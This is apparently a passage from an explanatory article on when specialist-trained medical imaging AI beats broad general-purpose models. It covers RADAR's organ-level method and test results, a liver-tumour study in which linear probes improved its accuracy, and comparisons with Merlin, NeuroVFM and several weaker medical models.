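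RADAR separates the organs in a scan and, during training, links each one to the matching part of the report. After training, it compares each organ with phrases that describe a finding as present or absent, instead of writing an answer as a chatbot does. Working organ by organ keeps a small abnormality in the pancreas from being obscured by the normal tissue that makes up most of the scan.

On nearly 40,000 routine examinations, RADAR had an average AUC of 0.913. In a comparison on 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, according to The Paper's *First Expert-Level General Medical Imaging AI Appears in Science* (2026), a Chinese news report. The three who beat it were all senior. When radiologists used RADAR's prompts, their sensitivity rose by about 10% and they read each scan 30.7% faster. As in many such tests, the radiologists had the scans but not the usual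 patient history.

Some of RADAR's test data differed from its training data. AI Era's *Hinton Was Wrong!* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese technology article, reports an average AUC of about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans. These tests covered different lists of findings, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but nothing suggests that performance collapsed on new patients. The published accounts compare RADAR with radiologists and not with GPT, Gemini or Claude, so they are good evidence that specialist training works but don't measure its advantage over broad training.

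Even RADAR may need adapting to a new task. *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it could identify the type of liver tumour in 517 patients from a hospital that had not supplied its training data. As released, RADAR was right in 54.4% of cases and labelled 31% of the malignant tumours as haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Its developers had trained it to judge whether each finding was present, not to choose between diagnoses.

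Yamagishi and colleagues then left RADAR unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal representation of the liver. Accuracy on the same scans rose to about 76%. When the probe used all four scans taken as the contrast dye moved through the body, accuracy reached 79.9%, and it misclassified only 1% of the malignant tumours as haemangioma. RADAR's internal representation evidently contained much of the information needed to tell the tumours apart, but its answers did not reflect this.

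Merlin, a CT model from Stanford, gained less. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin outperformed tools built for single tasks, but on the liver tumours it reached only 60.9% with a probe and all four scans. Merlin had trained on about 15,000 scans, far fewer than RADAR, and its internal description probably contained less of the necessary detail, which more help of this kind would not supply.

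Without adjustment, the probe did not improve accuracy at another hospital. On 82 scans from a second dataset, RADAR scored 72.0% without a probe and 65.9% with the probe from the first hospital. Adjusting the probe's output with local cases raised accuracy to 76.8%, but six of 47 malignant tumours were then labelled as haemangioma, up from none. This change in errors matters more for patients than the differences in accuracy, which are uncertain with so few scans.

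### Where each kind of training helps

Specialist training seems to help most when the task is fixed, the important signs are subtle, and hospitals hold a large archive of similar images with reports. Checking abdominal scans for a long list of findings and reading brain scans both fit this description. On brain scans, NeuroVFM, a model trained on one health system's images, beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at writing reports and sorting cases by urgency, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (2026). NeuroVFM still needs testing in other health systems. Specialist training can also reduce the data needed to learn later tasks. The radiology model in *Pillar-0* (2025) detected brain haemorrhages with an AUC above 0.95 using a twentieth of the data that the next most efficient model needed.

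Calling a model medical is weak evidence that it reads medical images well. LLaVA-Med finished last on SMMILE, SkinGPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4.1 on hospital skin cases, and medical models on RadLE 2.0 often gave confident wrong answers. These models had specialist training, but much of it was applied to older or smaller language models.

Broad training helps more than specialist training when the question is unpredictable or the answer depends on knowledge from outside the image, such as a patient's history or rare diseases. It may also be enough when the model already has the relevant information but the questions are poorly asked. On emotion, for example, asking better questions and using the models' probabilities brought ordinary open models level with a fine-tuned one. For deepfakes, specialist training keeps its advantage only while new fakes resemble the old ones.

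A hospital could also use general-purpose and specialist models together. *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist-Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes a system in which a general-purpose model receives predictions and some similar past cases from small specialist models before it answers. This could combine the specialists' precision with broader medical knowledge. But a model that copies a solved case from its prompt, as in the SMMILE answers, may copy a specialist's mistake just as readily.
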